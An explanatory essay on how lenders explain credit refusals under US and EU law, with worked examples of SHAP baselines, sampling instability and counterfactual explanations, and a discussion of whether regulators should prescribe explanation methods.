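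The 2025 draft included explainability among the life cycle controls. According to Hogan Lovells, a firm would assess the risk of each use of AI to decide how much explainability that use required. If the final text keeps that arrangement, firms have until October 2028 to meet the expectation and can still choose their method.

### Reasons for a refusal under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, called an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to respond. The lender must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score is not enough.

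The official interpretations of Regulation B advise that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system used, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. However, the lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. A US notice is therefore a short list without numbers, and the most important question is which features it includes.

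The interpretations also describe two ways to choose the reasons in a credit-scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable. For a linear score, the two methods amount to computing SHAP values with different baselines, and they can give different reasons.

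The earlier linear score rises by 2 points per $1,000 of income and falls by 1 point per $1,000 of debt. The applicant earns $30,000 and owes $40,000.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Points from income | Points from debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $38,000 | $10,000 | −16 | −30 |
| Applicants who only just passed | $40,000 | $30,000 | −20 | −10 |

Debt is the main reason under one approved method and income under the other. A notice based on this model would list both, but with 20 features, the choice of comparison group could determine which four the applicant sees.

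The two methods suit scorecards, which award separate points for each factor. A neural network has no such points, because the effect of income may depend on debt. SHAP can give each feature a number, which is convenient for writing notices. But neither Regulation B nor its interpretations mention SHAP, so the lender has to judge whether its results are similar enough to those of the two methods.

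In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders against picking a reason from its sample form if it didn't reflect the real one.

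Both circulars were among 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers acting for consumers, reports that the Bureau objected to guidance that adds to the burden of compliance, but did not criticise the content of any particular document (NCLC, 2025). The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretations. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed amendments to other parts of Regulation B.

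NCLC argues that the circulars' reasoning is as persuasive in court as before. It advocates for consumers and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that the circulars only interpreted an existing duty. The larger change may be in enforcement, because the Bureau said it was doing less itself and leaving more to others. A refused applicant may therefore now depend more on states and private lawsuits.

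### Reasons for a refusal under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too weak.

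The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

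The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it is only one way to comply. A counterfactual has an advantage over feature attribution because the company can check it by running the model on the changed data. The Court's suggestion doesn't specify which of the many possible changes the company should mention.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the company that provides such a system to make it transparent enough for a lender to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover any features for explaining that output. The article doesn't specify a technique.

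Article 86 lets a person ask a lender for an explanation if the lender relied on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them, and they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can cover a decision that a loan officer made with the system's help, which may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

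In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 13 is among the postponed duties, but Article 86 probably isn't, at least not directly. The European Commission's proposal delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that wording, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

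A lender could still argue that the right in Article 86 has no effect until the rules for classifying a system as high-risk apply, because the article covers only high-risk systems. Those rules are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the proposal delayed. Until a court or an authoritative interpretation settles the point, an applicant refused by a fully automated system has a safer claim under the GDPR.

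### One refusal, two notices

A US lender's notice could mislead an applicant even if every reason on it had lowered their score. Suppose the lender uses a linear score that falls by 1 point for every $1,000 owed on credit cards and rises by half a point for every month of credit history. An applicant misses the pass mark by 4 points. Three other features clearly lowered the score most, so the lender only has to choose a fourth reason. Compared with all past applicants, card debt lowered this applicant's score by 6 points and a short credit history lowered it by 5, so the fourth reason should be card debt.

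The lender's software, however, computes SHAP values against a random sample of 100 past applicants. If the standard deviation is $15,000 for card debt and 30 months for credit history, each attribution has a standard error of 1.5 points. Assuming the two errors are independent, the 1-point gap between the attributions has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and credit history would replace card debt on the notice in about 32% of samples.

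Suppose that $6,000 of the card debt belongs to someone with a similar name. Removing it would raise the score by 6 points, enough for approval. An applicant whose notice mentions card debt has a reason to check the figure and dispute it, while one whose notice mentions credit history may instead wait eight months to gain the missing 4 points. US law entitles refused applicants to a free copy of the credit report used, so they might find the mistake anyway, but the notice about credit history would have directed their attention elsewhere.

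An examiner who read either notice alone would see nothing wrong, because both features lowered the score. With a linear model, the lender can fix this by using the averages of all past applicants. With a complex model, it can use a larger sample and repeat the calculation. If the fourth and fifth reasons keep changing places, it can list both, since the official interpretations discourage a fifth reason but don't forbid it.

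A counterfactual would avoid the random sample. The lender could tell the applicant that $4,000 less card debt, or eight more months of credit history, would have led to approval. Both statements are exactly true of the model. But if the lender mentioned only credit history, the applicant would still miss the clue about the wrong debt.

### Why the rules don't name a tool

Regulators give several reasons for leaving the method open. The US banking agencies say a practice that works for one bank may not work for another with different risks. They left out generative AI because it is changing quickly. In Singapore, according to Tan, MAS noted strong support among those it consulted for guidelines that are based on principles and proportionate to risk. The insurance supervisors want explanations to suit their audience, since an auditor needs more technical detail than a policyholder.

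Pérez-Cruz and colleagues come closest to giving a scientific reason. They say the lack of established or globally accepted methods is a barrier to meeting model risk rules, especially for newer kinds of AI. They also report that some supervisors worry that strict requirements would block useful innovation. But they are giving their own views, not a regulator's official explanation of its rules.

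The claim that regulators haven't named a tool because the research is unsettled is therefore mostly an inference, though a reasonable one. A regulator that named one, for example by requiring every lender to list the four features with the most negative SHAP values, would have to answer questions on which researchers still disagree.

The rule would first need a baseline. Regulation B accepts both comparison groups in the table above, although they can produce different reasons. Comparing applicants with people who only just passed seems more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time, while comparing them with all applicants better shows what was unusual about their application. There is no accepted technical rule for choosing between these purposes.

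The regulator would also have to decide how much instability to tolerate. Suppose it required the order of the fourth and fifth reasons to be correct in 95% of samples. In the card-debt example, the lender would need about 1,200 past applicants in each sample instead of 100. If the two reasons were 0.1 points apart, the lender would need about 120,000. If they were tied, no sample would be large enough, so the rule would have to allow ties. The regulator would also have to decide whether the reasons should stay the same when the model is retrained, which a larger sample can't ensure.

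When features are correlated, conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model never uses, whereas marginal SHAP can't. In the US, the official interpretations require the reasons in a notice to relate to factors actually scored, which seems to favour marginal SHAP. They don't settle whether a lender should list related features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, separately or as a group, although that choice can determine which reason comes first.

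Even with a complete set of instructions, an examiner could confirm only that the lender had calculated the SHAP values properly, not that the four features were the principal reasons for the refusal. Exact SHAP values can credit a feature that made no difference, such as the savings in the earlier bank example, and fidelity scores can conflict. The regulator would therefore first have to define "principal reason".

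### Should regulators be more specific?

FinRegLab has argued for more guidance on how lenders choose and use explanation tools. In its tests, some tools identified the reasons for refusals much better than others, so a lender that relied on a product's popularity might choose badly. Clearer expectations could also help cautious lenders that would otherwise avoid a better model for fear that an examiner might object.

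The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA) represents about 150 firms, including banks, asset managers and law firms. In its response to Singapore's draft, ASIFMA (2026) asked for flexibility on explainability because practices are still evolving. It suggested that checks on a model's outputs, such as back-testing, might be appropriate in some cases. But it wanted MAS to be clearer about what firms must tell customers, including whether they must mention particular features of the model and how customers should be able to seek redress.

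Back-testing compares predictions with what later happened. It can show that a credit model predicts defaults well, but not why the model rejected a particular applicant, so it can't replace the reasons in a rejection notice.

ASIFMA also objected to a requirement that firms be able to reproduce a model's results, which it considers unrealistic for machine learning. The objection is fair for models that update continuously or generate text, but much weaker for an ordinary credit model that stays fixed between versions. A lender that keeps the model version, the applicant's data, the baseline, the settings and the random seed should normally be able to reproduce both the score and the explanation.

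Critics such as Bordt and colleagues and Rudin would go further and keep post-hoc explanations out of high-stakes or disputed decisions. They have a good argument in US law, which requires a lender's notice to state the actual principal reasons for its decision. A lender that can't check its explanation can't be sure that it has met this requirement.

This argument is weaker against a counterfactual that the lender has tested on the model, so a ban on all post-hoc methods would remove some statements that an applicant could safely rely on. It could also prevent lenders from using a more accurate model that would approve people whom a simple one would wrongly refuse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that developers should justify a complex model against simpler ones, which would at least show whether the complex model had this benefit.

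A regulator could also specify how lenders must test their reasons without specifying how they produce them. For example, it could require a lender to reset each feature it cites to the comparison group's average and rerun the model. This would expose a reason that had no effect, such as the savings in the bank example. If the lender tested only the four features it had listed, it would miss the mistake in the card-debt notice, because resetting credit history also raises the score. It would have to test the features it left out to find that card debt mattered more. The regulator would also have to specify when lenders must test features in combination, since testing them one at a time can miss joint effects.
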